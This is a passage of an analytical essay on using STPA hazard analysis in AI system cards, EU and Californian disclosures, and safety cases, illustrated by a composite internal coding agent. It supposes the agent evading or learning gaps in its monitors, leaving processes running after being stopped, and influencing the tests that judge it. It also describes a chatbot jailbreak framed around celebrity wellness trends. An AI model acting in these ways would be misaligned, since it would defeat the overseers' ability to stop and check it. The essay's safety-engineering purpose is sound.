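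These findings are based on published documents, so a company may have an owner for each action without having published the name, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. Merging several companies' documents may also hide gaps, because a role that only one company has described fills the row for the composite. Still, OpenAI's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, suggests that the ownership gap is real. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian statute, which identifies a legal entity but not the person or team that assesses catastrophic risk.

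Each "unknown" verdict marks something the published concept depends on but outsiders cannot check, so it becomes a disclosure requirement. For example, if the concept relies on someone keeping the list of permitted commands up to date, the developer should disclose who does so and how they learn that the list has become too loose. This is a practical way for card writers to choose what to add, because it starts from claims the developer has already made in public.

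### A draft entry, in two versions

Developers can disclose some facts once, such as who has authority to stop the agent, but others go out of date, such as how long a stop takes in practice. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report periodically on the facts that change, with figures such as monitoring coverage, the time from alert to intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the agent's restrictions. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they propose publishing summarised or redacted indicators and giving the full data confidentially to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor.

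The coding-agent analysis might yield the entry below. It is an illustration, and a real company would have to supply the missing facts.

| Item | Public card | Auditor's file |
|---|---|---|
| Use covered | Internal coding agent that can change the company's codebase | Teams, repositories and permissions involved |
| Loss | People lose control over the company's infrastructure or codebase (L-6) | All losses considered, including any the company chose not to analyse |
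| Hazard | The agent works faster than oversight can detect problems and intervene (H-6) | Volume of agent activity compared with review capacity |
| Unsafe control action | Oversight stops an instance too late, after harmful output (UCA-4.3a) | Each late stop, with its consequences |
| Known causes | Slow approval (GLS-3); warnings that arrive late or not at all (GLS-11) | Time lost at each step; warnings lost among routine data (GLS-16) |
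| Safeguards | Automated monitoring; human review before code enters the shared codebase | Activity the monitors do not cover, and known ways round them |
| Evidence | Human review about 30 minutes after an interaction ends; share of stops made within the time limit (company to supply) | Records of every alert and stop, so that the auditor can recalculate the share |
| Condition of use | If oversight falls behind, the company slows the agent or holds back its output (SC-6b) | Each occasion when this happened or should have |
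| Power to withdraw the model | A named role (company to supply) | The person, a deputy and records of practice drills |
| Not covered | Harm to people outside the company | Any separate analysis of that harm |

The draft lists the late stop under H-6, the closest fit, instead of H-4. It also reports the share of stops made within the limit instead of the average stopping time. If most stops took two minutes and one took six hours, the average could look reassuring even though the stop that mattered came far too late.

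Publishing such an entry would give away less than it might seem, because developers already publish some of this information voluntarily. Besides the half-hour delay, OpenAI reports that its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Anthropic has reported that its staff review roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week. Both companies acknowledge gaps in coverage and known ways of evading their monitors. In the composite company, the operator does not disclose the details of those gaps even to the model it monitors. Coding agents can read documentation about their own safeguards, and they might read a public card too. Details that would help an attacker or the agent choose when or how to evade monitoring therefore belong in the auditor's file.

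If the information is split, the public has to trust that the summary matches the data. The scheme protects outsiders only if the auditor can compare the summary with the data and say publicly when they differ.

### The Hazard-Aware System Card

The closest existing format is the Hazard-Aware System Card, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose in the same paper. They want cards that software can read, that developers update with each version, and that include a record of hazards and fixes. The format has three essential parts:

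- a system blueprint, covering the architecture, the flow of data, the models used, and the system's intent and scope;
- a hazard analysis, with a log of possible harms found through exercises such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), a probability score for each, and the guardrails against it;
- a record of the security flaws and safety hazards fixed in the current version.

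Each hazard gets an AI Safety Hazard (ASH) identifier, such as ASH-2025-0023, modelled on the public numbering of software vulnerabilities. Without a central body, developers would number their own hazards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit this could cause overlapping numbers and confusion, but think it better than having no identifiers.

The worked example is an invented health chatbot. Users find that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team identifies this as a new variant of a known hazard and labels it ASH-2025-0142. Engineers make a separate checking model more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions, and add an instruction telling the chatbot to defer to medical professionals. The developer then publishes version 1.3 of the card, with the identifier, a summary of the change, the parts affected and a link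 to an internal incident report.

STPA results would fit this structure quite well. The blueprint could include the control structure, the log could link each hazard to a loss, and readers would be able to follow one hazard across versions by its identifier. However, Sidhpurwala and colleagues define a safety hazard as unexpected behaviour or output outside the intent and scope of the system's design, which differs from STPA's definition. If an oversight team follows its approval procedure but stops the agent too late, that would not obviously count as a hazard, because everyone behaved as designed. The same is true of the rental cars whose anti-theft devices stranded them on the ferries. STPA was developed to find such cases, so a card would need a wider definition of hazard to include them.

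The probability score causes a similar problem. Sidhpurwala and colleagues define it as the chance that the hazard occurs given an input, which makes sense for a prompt that might get past a filter, but a slow approval procedure has no such input. For STPA entries, the developer could replace the score with a measurement, such as the time it takes to stop an instance.

To avoid helping attackers, the format would have the developer publish the design, evaluation methods and high-level hazards, but share details such as filter thresholds and successful attack prompts only through trusted channels. Sidhpurwala and colleagues support this by comparison with open-source software, where publishing code exposed flaws to more scrutiny and brought faster fixes. The comparison is weaker for language models because a software patch usually fixes a particular flaw, whereas the chatbot's developers in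 the example were already dealing with a variant of an attack they had seen before. Publishing the general type of attack might help attackers find the next variant.

They also propose generating cards automatically from the records developers create as they build and test a system, with one version for internal use and another for the public. They provide proof-of-concept code that does this with sample data. Automation could keep model versions, filter settings and test results up to date, and it would make a two-tier scheme less work to run. Someone would still have to redo the relevant part of the STPA to decide whether a new permission for the coding agent creates a new hazard.

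### What the law already asks developers to document

Developers of the most advanced models already have to document much of this for regulators. The EU's AI Act requires them to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure. A Code of Practice translates these duties into specific measures. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, while other companies have to show that they comply in other ways.

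Under the Code, a company submits a Safety and Security Model Report before release and updates it as risks change. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers how the company identified, analysed and mitigated risks, along with model behaviour, external evaluations and material changes. The company could use STPA to identify the risks, and the loss scenarios from STPA would explain why each mitigation is there.

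The Code has the same difficulty with models and systems. Its safety chapter (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and "not AI systems", although the principle that sets this limit is about assessing risk in context. The chapter therefore doesn't cover the hospital's sepsis tool or any assistant the hospital builds on someone else's model. The transparency chapter (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025) partly addresses this. Signatories commit to keeping model documentation up to date and giving relevant information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. This information is the natural place for constraints on deployers, because it reaches the people who have to meet them more directly than a public card does.

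The Model Report also covers how the developer intends the model to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists what this part should include. The items are the principles the model should follow, how it should rank competing instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. In STPA terms, this intended behaviour is the control algorithm of a model that acts as a controller, as the coding agent does. GovAI also proposes that companies include the system prompts (standing instructions) for all their own products that use the model, so the report would cover some of the system around the model.

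California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to Carlucci and colleagues, developers must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that models evade oversight, and produce quarterly summaries. They must report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. The quarterly summary is the closest legal counterpart to the draft entry for the coding agent, since both concern a model used inside the company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents to the state.

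One document can serve several of these laws. OpenAI uses its Model Report for both the EU Code and California's transparency reports, and publishes details in system cards at launch. It also documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. An STPA would be a good source for those conditions. If the company accepted the coding agent because it judged that oversight could stop it in time, the loss scenarios describe how oversight could lose that ability.

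Much of what STPA produces falls outside these laws, however. OpenAI's framework defines the risks it covers as severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Most of the losses in the coding-agent analysis, such as damage to the company's reputation, would not qualify unless they led to something much worse. Carlucci and colleagues note that current AI regulation does not generally require developers to disclose how well their controls work in daily operation. A company could meet these duties by describing its oversight function, without publishing how long it takes to stop an agent.

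### Keeping the list short enough to read

If a company with dozens of products published its hazard analyses in full, the result could easily run to thousands of items, and readers would have little chance of finding the few that mattered. For one use of one agent with only three controllers, Carlucci and colleagues list 95 items, before counting any safeguards or evidence: six losses, eight hazards, 24 system constraints, 22 unsafe control actions and 35 types of loss scenario.

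The upper levels of an STPA analysis are short, so a public card could have one entry per hazard (eight for the coding agent), each with the most important unsafe control action and known causes. The rest would go to the auditor. Meta also keeps its 22 system cards short. They cover features such as the Facebook feed, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe them as written for general readers.

A developer that publishes only the most important items can leave out the embarrassing ones. The card should therefore include the rule the developer used to choose items and how many it left out at each level. An auditor with the full list could then check whether the developer had followed its rule. Other readers could at least see that a card mentioning one unsafe control action had left out the other 21.

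The card should always include the full list of losses, because the list is short and shows the scope of the rest of the analysis. Rismani and colleagues argue that making analysts list losses at the start cannot force them to be thorough but does let others challenge omissions. That works only if the people likely to object can see the list.

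## Building a safety case from STPA results

A safety case, unlike a system card, requires the developer to argue that each hazard is under control. The developer breaks the claim that the system is safe into smaller claims until each can be checked against evidence. STPA could supply these smaller claims because it already links losses, step by step, to their causes.

### Two notations

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a record such as a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a company claims that its staff can stop the coding agent within five minutes, and its evidence is a log of fifty timed stops. The argument is the reason for thinking that those fifty stops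 resemble a real emergency. Without it, a reader cannot tell how well the log supports the claim. Higher up the tree, arguments connect a claim to several smaller claims instead of to evidence.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has much the same structure under other names. A goal is a claim, a strategy is an argument, and a solution is a reference to evidence. GSN also has separate boxes for context, justifications, and assumptions (statements the developer deliberately leaves unsupported).

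### Where frontier AI safety cases get their claims

Much of the published work on safety cases for frontier AI consists of sketches and templates, in which the smaller claims come from a particular threat and a general type of argument. For example, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have written a template for a "cyber inability" argument, in which the developer argues that a model cannot do serious harm through cyberattacks. In another sketch, on AI control, the developer argues that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause harm. The threats come from the unstructured methods that Mylius found in developers' safety frameworks.

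Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this work from the standpoint of safety engineering. They say it concentrates on the moment of deployment, when a developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that the model is safe to release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the test flights ended without a crash. They also cite a framework that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They want developers to identify hazards and control risks from early in development, and to write the safety case from the results.

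Their criticism is of research papers, so it may not apply to the safety cases that companies write for themselves. But Feakins and colleagues note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to this research in their safety frameworks. STPA would answer only part of the criticism. It gives developers a systematic way to find claims, but a company that ran it the week before release would still be arguing for the safety of a model it had already built.

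### From losses to evidence

Mylius works through a CAE case for a generic threat. In paraphrase, the developer goes through these steps:

1. It claims that the system is safe to deploy in a stated context.
2. It argues that this is true if none of the listed losses occurs.
3. It makes a separate claim for each loss, that this loss will not occur.
4. It argues that preventing certain hazards will prevent the loss.
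5. It claims that each hazard will not arise, because particular control actions prevent it.
6. For each control action, it identifies the ways in which the action could be unsafe.
7. For each unsafe control action, it identifies the loss scenarios that contribute to it.
8. It gives evidence that mitigations are in place or that safety requirements have been met.

Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios describe what can go wrong, so the developer has to reverse them before using them as claims. "Oversight stops the agent too late" becomes "oversight does not stop the agent too late". This claim is absolute, and a developer rarely has grounds to say that something will never happen. It could set a limit instead, such as one late stop in a thousand, but the limit would have to come from outside the STPA.

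The outline also leaves out loss scenarios in which a controller gives the right command but the command has no effect. STPA covers these cases, but the outline places every loss scenario under an unsafe control action. In GLS-28, a scenario type from the coding-agent analysis, processes the agent started keep running after someone stops the agent. Carlucci and colleagues trace this to UCA-1.1, in which an engineer fails to stop an unresponsive agent, although in GLS-28 the engineer did stop it. A developer using the outline would therefore need to add a claim, alongside the unsafe control actions, that commands take effect.

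### A fragment for the coding agent

The table below applies the outline to the late-stop branch of the coding-agent example. The evidence in the last four rows is hypothetical.

| Level | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent is safe enough for internal use, on stated tasks and with stated permissions | Claims for losses L-1 to L-6 |
| Loss | People keep control over the company's infrastructure and codebase (L-6) | Claims for the seven hazards that lead to L-6 |
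| Hazard | The agent does not work faster than oversight can detect problems and intervene (H-6) | Claims for each command that bears on H-6 |
| Control action | Oversight's stop command helps to keep the agent within that limit | Claims for each way the command could be unsafe, and that it takes effect |
| Unsafe control action | Oversight does not stop an instance too late (UCA-4.3a) | Claims for the four scenarios below |
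| Loss scenario | Approval does not delay a stop (GLS-3) | Written authority for staff on duty to stop the agent; times from unannounced drills |
| Loss scenario | Warnings arrive in time (GLS-11) | Delivery times for planted warnings, including when the queue is long |
| Loss scenario | Staff notice serious warnings among routine ones (GLS-16) | Share of planted warnings that staff found on ordinary working days |
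| Loss scenario | Automated pipelines do not pick up harmful output before a stop (GLS-27) | Tests showing that the pipelines hold output until a check is complete |

Drawing the fragment exposes a problem with the design. Staff at the composite company review sessions about half an hour after they end, so they cannot stop harm during a session when only their review would catch it. Code review protects the shared codebase, but the agent may already have run harmful commands that were on the permitted list. The claim about late stops is therefore false for those sessions. The company could hold the agent's output until a check is complete, as constraint SC-6b suggests, or narrow the top claim to tasks whose effects staff can reverse after half an hour.

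The fragment also shows that a safety case depends on the links between STPA entries. Carlucci and colleagues trace only two unsafe control actions to H-6, the agent writing code after an engineer has cancelled the task and the agent running commands outside its task. A case built directly from their table would claim that oversight keeps up with the agent without covering oversight's speed. The fragment covers speed only because it moves UCA-4.3a to H-6, as the draft card entry did.

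### Two other constructions

*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) presents a GSN pattern for building a safety argument from STPA, fault trees or failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). One module of the pattern divides the argument by kind of hazard, another follows the chosen technique's reasoning from effect to cause, and a third covers countermeasures. With a fault tree, the developer argues that it has removed the most likely combinations of failures or made them rare enough. With FMEA, it argues that it has dealt with the failures that rank highest for risk. With STPA, it argues that design measures address every unsafe control action and the hazard it leads to.

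Gleirscher and Carlan's worked example is a train door controller. A train could depart with its doors open if the main door sensor and the additional infrared sensors are all faulty, so the engineers specify more robust sensors. Using FMEA, they also find that the controller might miscalculate the door's position, so they add fault detection. The example doesn't include STPA, so it does not show how well the STPA part of the pattern works. Gleirscher and Carlan also taught an early version of the pattern to 18 master's students, who had applied all three techniques to practice systems. Four of the six groups could use it directly to build an argument from their analyses.

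For the coding agent, fault trees and FMEA would mostly help with equipment questions, such as how often the alert server and its backup go down together. STPA is better suited to problems such as a slow approval procedure. The countermeasures module would help throughout, because it has separate claims that the developer has identified the right requirement, built the measure and verified it. In Mylius's outline, evidence that a mitigation is "in place" would be enough, but a warning system can be in place without working.

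Leveson has raised the concern that people writing a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. Gleirscher and Carlan reply that the hazard analysis under their pattern starts from the opposite goal of finding dangers. This helps only if the people who write the case include in it everything the analysts found.

In *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*, Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024) of the German Aerospace Center keep the system design, the STPA and the safety case in one computer model. A script reads the STPA entries and generates a GSN safety case with six levels: losses, hazards, control actions, unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and mitigations. They added the control action level to an earlier pattern so that reviewers can see whether the analysts missed a control action.

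Each level of their case comes with assumptions, and each assumption needs a justification, which is a task that someone has to carry out. At the level of control actions, for instance, one assumption is that the analysts have found all the unsafe ones, and the justification is a peer review. The software flags assumptions with no justification, justifications that nobody has carried out, and empty lists. They demonstrated it on a simplified system that advises pilots how to avoid collisions. They had accepted the planned justifications for 12 assumptions but carried out only eight, so a reader can see how much of the checking remains.

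The software checks whether someone has recorded a review, but not how good the review was. Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that automation may create a false sense of confidence. In minutes, a company could generate a safety case for the coding agent that looks complete but repeats every wrong link in the company's analysis.

### How quickly the case grows

An invented system with 20 control actions shows the scale. An analyst considers four types of unsafety for each action, and then four kinds of scenario for each type:

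20 × 4 × 4 = 320 items to consider

Some combinations will not apply, but others will produce several scenarios. The coding-agent analysis yielded about 250 scenarios from only seven control actions. At that rate, 20 actions would yield about 700. If the developer followed Gleirscher and Carlan in showing that it had identified, built and verified a measure for each of the 320 items, it would have to support 960 claims at the bottom of the tree alone.

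Repetition makes the tree even larger. The eight hazards in the coding-agent analysis have 37 links to the six losses, so a case with a separate branch for each loss would include the argument about most hazards several times. Ahlbrecht and colleagues avoid this by using one goal for all the losses and another for all the hazards. Their script is meant to link to an existing scenario or mitigation instead of copying it.

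Grouping similar scenarios also shortens a case, but the evidence may not cover the whole group. For example, GLS-3 covers delays in decisions by both the oversight function and the engineers, so drills with the oversight staff would not show how long an engineer takes to decide.

Small doubts about individual claims can greatly reduce confidence in a tree this size. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) explain in *Assurance 2.0* that if every step of reasoning is conclusive and the claims at the bottom are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each. With 320 claims, that is about 73% if confidence in each is 99.9%, and about 4% if it is 99%. These figures are only a rough guide because real claims are not independent. One overworked team, for example, could undermine dozens of them. Still, the figures suggest that a reviewer should not accept a long case just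 because each claim looks nearly certain.

### The premises of the argument

Without the diagrams, the argument has five premises:

1. The analysts have listed every loss that matters.
2. They have listed every hazard that could lead to those losses.
3. The control structure they drew matches the real system.
4. They have found every unsafe control action, along with the scenarios behind it.
5. The measures against those scenarios work.

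The conclusion is that the system is safe enough for the stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask the developer to state each completeness premise as a separate claim, which they call a side claim, and support it with evidence. Mylius's outline has no side claims, so an item that the analysts missed would leave no visible gap in the tree.

#### The losses

The list of losses can include all of the company's own losses but omit other people's. For example, even a flawless safety case built on the coding-agent analysis would not directly address harm to the public. Reviews by people outside the company would be useful evidence of whether the list is complete, as would a comparison with the harms that regulators require developers to assess. With any list, the developer can make the top claim more honest by stating whose losses it covers.

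#### The hazards

Analysts can miss a hazard because nobody has seen it happen, or define one so broadly that it covers nearly everything. H-4, the state in which safeguards do not match the agent's capability, nearly restates "the agent is unsafe". Including such a broad hazard makes it easy to call the list complete, but proving that H-4 will not arise is then almost as hard as proving the top claim.

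A second method can help check the STPA results. Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for harm arising from ordinary variation in daily work. It produced four patterns, such as permissions and alert thresholds loosening together over months, and all four matched hazards already on the STPA list. This is mildly reassuring, but the same team did both analyses from the same public sources, so both could have missed the same hazards. Incident records or a separate team's list would be stronger evidence.

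#### The control structure

The control structure in the coding-agent analysis has three controllers, while the model the same researchers built from the published account has fifteen. The simpler structure is easier to work with, but some of what it leaves out matters to a safety case. For example, it omits a single function, included in the FRAM analysis, that sets the policies for the engineers, the agent, code review and monitoring. If those policies loosen, several safeguards weaken at once, although they may be counted as independent in the safety case.

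A structure can also match the official procedure and still be wrong about what people do. FRAM is meant for observing real work, but Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had only documents describing how the work should go. To test this premise, a company could follow a few real alerts from start to finish and record everyone who handled them. It could also ask its staff to draw the system themselves. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* asked participants to do this and used their maps in a full STPA. Any person or feedback route that appears in the staff's drawings but not in the analysts' diagram is evidence against the premise.

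#### The unsafe control actions

An analyst can easily overlook one of the ways a command can be unsafe. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a 2026 tool that guards against this. A language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure, and ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and way the command can be unsafe. The language model must fill each slot or explain why that combination does not apply.

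The coding agent's seven commands would give 28 slots. Carlucci and colleagues fill in 19 and put a dash in the other nine, and their table gives no reasons for the dashes. Most of the dashes concern the duration of commands and may be harmless. But one is in the timing column for oversight's command to replace the agent's output with a trusted model's. A late replacement could be as dangerous as a late stop, because pipelines may already have picked up the harmful output. Requiring a written reason for every empty slot would probably have revealed this gap.

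Filling every slot would not prove the premise. The software cannot create slots for a command that is missing from the control structure, and a slot filled with one problem may leave out others. A stop command, for example, can come too early as well as too late. Branches with few unsafe control actions are also a warning sign. Only one unsafe control action leads to H-7, in which the agent has influenced the tests or monitoring tools used to judge it, and that action concerns the agent writing harmful code. The control structure includes nobody responsible for the tests, so the analysis could not identify mistakes such a person might make.

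It is even harder to list every scenario that could lead to the unsafe actions, because there is no fixed set of causes to work through. The next section covers how complete STPA analyses tend to be in practice.

#### The measures

A documented safety measure can still fail to work. In the public sources behind the composite company, Carlucci and colleagues found that a developer had not evaluated the sandboxing and automatic blocking for its most autonomous agents against its own list of risk pathways. Their FRAM analysis also suggests how human review could become less independent, since the reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code and may confirm what the agent intended instead of checking what the code does.

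The evidence for a measure should be hard to obtain if the measure does not work. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a formula from the philosophy of science for thinking about this. If *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim, the strength of the evidence is

[P(*e* given *c*) − P(*e* given not *c*)] ÷ [P(*e* given *c*) + P(*e* given not *c*)]

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and below 0 for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that oversight stops the agent in time. If the company announces a drill in advance, a good team might pass 95% of the time and a slow one 80%, which gives about 0.09. A pass is then very weak evidence for the claim, since a slow team would probably pass too. With an unannounced drill, the figures might be 90% and 20%, which gives about 0.64. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby advise rough judgements over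 calculation in most cases.

Measures that work individually can also interfere with each other. If the company tells its oversight staff to stop agents faster, they will probably stop more agents that are working normally (UCA-4.2). In GLS-32, such false alarms erode trust, and people become less likely to issue or obey later stop commands. The developer therefore has to show that the measures work together, which testing each one separately would not do.

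### Entering loss scenarios as defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim in a safety case might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby make defeaters central to their Assurance 2.0 approach and compare the search for them with the search for hazards. They distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence does not justify the claim, for example that staff knew about the drill beforehand. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of a stop that came six hours late.

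The developer has to answer each defeater by showing that it is not a real problem or by changing the system or the case. Some doubts will remain, and the developer may accept them after examining them and deciding that they would not change the conclusion. The defeaters and answers stay in the case for reviewers to read.

Loss scenarios could go into a safety case as reasons to doubt its claims. For the late stop, the developer would claim that oversight stops the agent in time and support this directly with results from unannounced drills. It would then raise slow approval, late warnings, buried warnings and fast pipelines as doubts, and answer each one.

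When a safety case treats scenarios as sub-claims, the developer must support every one, and the reader can reject the case as soon as one lacks evidence. But the reader also has to trust that the list of scenarios is complete, and a long list of supported claims can look complete when it is not. When the case treats scenarios as defeaters, the reader sees a claim with its main evidence and can concentrate on whether the answers to the objections are convincing. It is also clearer where to add a new objection.

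Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, an unanswered defeater is enough to undermine a claim, so the burden of proof stays with the company making it. But a company could use the format without this rule, leave an awkward defeater marked "under review" and continue to rely on the claim. An outside reviewer would then have to show that the defeater was serious, probably without access to the company's data. A safety case that uses defeaters should therefore state what happens to a claim while a defeater is open, and who may add or close defeaters.

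Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. An STPA would give this team a starting point because it lists ways the system could become unsafe. The team would still need evidence that one of them is likely enough to matter.

Combining the two forms seems best. Hazards and unsafe control actions could be claims, because analysts can check their list of unsafe actions against a fixed set of slots. Loss scenarios work better as defeaters because they are open-ended. Where a list may be incomplete, Bloomfield and Rushby add an entry for "other doubts" and leave it unsupported. In the coding-agent case, this would be a fifth entry under the late stop, for causes of delay that nobody has thought of.

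## Whether such a safety case deserves confidence

Nancy Leveson, who created STAMP and wrote the STPA handbook with Thomas, is also one of the best-known critics of safety cases. *All we can do is find problems* (Surfing Complexity, 2020), a listener's account of a talk she gave in July 2020, reports her conclusion that anyone who uses hazard analysis to prove a system safe is misusing it and pursuing a futile goal. A safety case built from STPA results comes close to doing this, since it starts from the dangers that analysts found and ends with the claim that the system is safe enough. How far readers should trust that claim depends on whether her objection holds and on how good the analysis is.

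### Leveson's objection

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. Her main complaint is that such arguments invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already held and to neglect the rest. An engineer asked to write the case for the coding agent would probably start by collecting the drills that went well, without intending to mislead, because the task is to show that oversight works. Almost any system has some evidence in its favour, so a persuasive argument does little to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

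Leveson also objects to assuring safety only after the design is complete. In *Nancy's White Papers*, she lists a July 2020 paper on the difficulties of doing so. By then, as the STPA handbook also notes, a team may find it easier to explain a flaw away than to fix it. Leveson wants engineers to use hazard analysis earlier, to write the safety requirements that shape the design.

For regulation, Leveson prefers a prescribed process to an argument. In the thread "NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits" on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) wrote that a company following a required process does not select what to tell the regulator, so confirmation bias does not arise. Her example was SUBSAFE, the US submarine safety programme, which has an outstanding record and does not use safety cases. She doubted that the United States could find or fund enough regulators able to judge a safety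 argument. She also reported calls from American companies that hoped a safety case would free them from strict procedural standards. Carlucci and colleagues note that general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standards, so this last worry applies less to AI developers.

### How defenders of safety cases reply

Peter Wilkinson worked on the offshore safety case regimes that Britain set up after the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire and that Australia later developed. His review, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, shares its title with Leveson's paper. He wrote it in 2011 and revised it in 2014, and it is hosted on the website of the US Chemical Safety Board, which he was advising on the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem, but argues that a regulator's staff can counter it by rigorously challenging each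 case, a role he thinks Leveson pays too little attention to. He considers SUBSAFE a poor comparison because one organisation runs a small number of similar submarines, whereas offshore platforms differ widely in design and ownership.

Frontier AI seems more like the platforms, since each company builds its own models and safeguards and changes them often. But Wilkinson's answer works only if the regulator has access, expertise and the power to refuse. Leveson's point about capable regulators still applies where an AI developer chooses its own reviewer or reviews the case internally.

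Neither side can settle the matter with accident statistics. Leveson claimed in her 2011 paper that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for the claim and says the published North Sea data do not support it, although the data he links to start several years after Britain's safety case regime began. In the 2014 thread, Leveson called it "dicey at best" to link a country's accident rate to its style of regulation, noting that Britain's good record in workplace safety predates safety cases by at least a century. Her caution undermines defenders who cite the British record as well as her own earlier claim.

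Wilkinson's best positive evidence is a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra of the British regime's perceived benefits. Vectra found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards, mainly because companies had to examine their operations systematically, some of them for the first time. This benefit comes from the hazard analysis, so a company that ran a thorough STPA without writing a safety case might get much of it too.

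Both sides also cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case had missed obvious dangers. In a later speech, he described a culture of "paper safety", with long, obscure documents that assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Leveson treats the accident as evidence against safety cases, but *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave did not recommend abolishing safety cases, but he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would concentrate on managing risk. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea.

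Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, concede more to the critics. They reject the complaint that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, since early research already called for writing them alongside the design. But they find the risk of confirmation bias credible, and they describe the evidence that safety cases are worth their cost as poor. It is mostly interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. They propose that researchers write down several rival theories of how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour, including unfavourable ones, and test which fits best. Their admission carries some weight because all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated.

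Feakins and colleagues, also at York, extend the worry to frontier AI. They point out that the main papers proposing safety cases for AI justify them by their use in other industries. If AI developers leave out the practices those industries rely on, such as managing risk throughout development, that justification fails. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that safety cases have a good record in other industries. According to the earlier paper, which Habli also co-wrote, nobody has shown this rigorously. Feakins and colleagues also discuss Greenblatt's view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That reply describes good practice but does not show that AI developers would follow it.

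### Whether a better procedure removes the bias

The mailing-list exchange is also relevant to Leveson's preferred remedy. In summarizing the *NYTimes* thread, one participant identified her claim about confirmation bias as a point of scientific disagreement, but saw smaller differences over the need for strong review. Daniels (2014) quotes the thread at length, including a reply from Les Chambers, who had written the safety case for part of an underground railway. Chambers argued that any regime is open to bias if the developer supplies the evidence, because even true facts can be chosen selectively. He added that a record that a review took place often has no bearing on how effective the review was.

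Part of the dispute is about terminology. Chambers's case set out what the team had planned, what it did and the evidence, drawing on a hazard log the team had kept for three years. Leveson replied that everyone writes a final report like that and that it needs no special name. Peter Ladkin wrote in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that he knew companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that he saw no systematic bias in how assessors handled them. His observation is informal, but if it is typical, what a regime is called matters less than who checks the work.

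Hawkins would have engineers challenge the safety case as they write it. They break the top claim down by one level, for example into a claim for each hazard. Before going further, they look for reasons those claims might be false and deal with what they find. They repeat this at every level. An independent reviewer then examines the case, and the engineers revisit it when the system or its operation changes. Hawkins also separates the argument that each risk is under control from the argument for trusting the evidence, so that reviewers do not lose the first in a mass of material about procedures and staff qualifications.

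The worked example is an insulin infusion pump with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. It shows how the steps fit together but does not test whether they reduce bias. Searching for counter-arguments at every level should make them harder to ignore, but before the independent review, the people searching may be the same ones who want the case to succeed.

The notation might also matter. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes producing a case untainted by confirmation bias as extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, and ran an experiment on whether the notation influences the argument's structure. That question is narrower than Leveson's complaint. Two arguments with different structures can still leave out the same unfavorable test result, so a company that changed notation to remove bias would be addressing only part of the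 problem.

### What STPA changes

Building the safety case from STPA results weakens the part of Leveson's objection that concerns the search for dangers. Gleirscher and Carlan argue the same about hazard analysis in general. In the coding-agent example, an engineer collecting evidence of safety would have had little reason to look for the half-hour gap in review.

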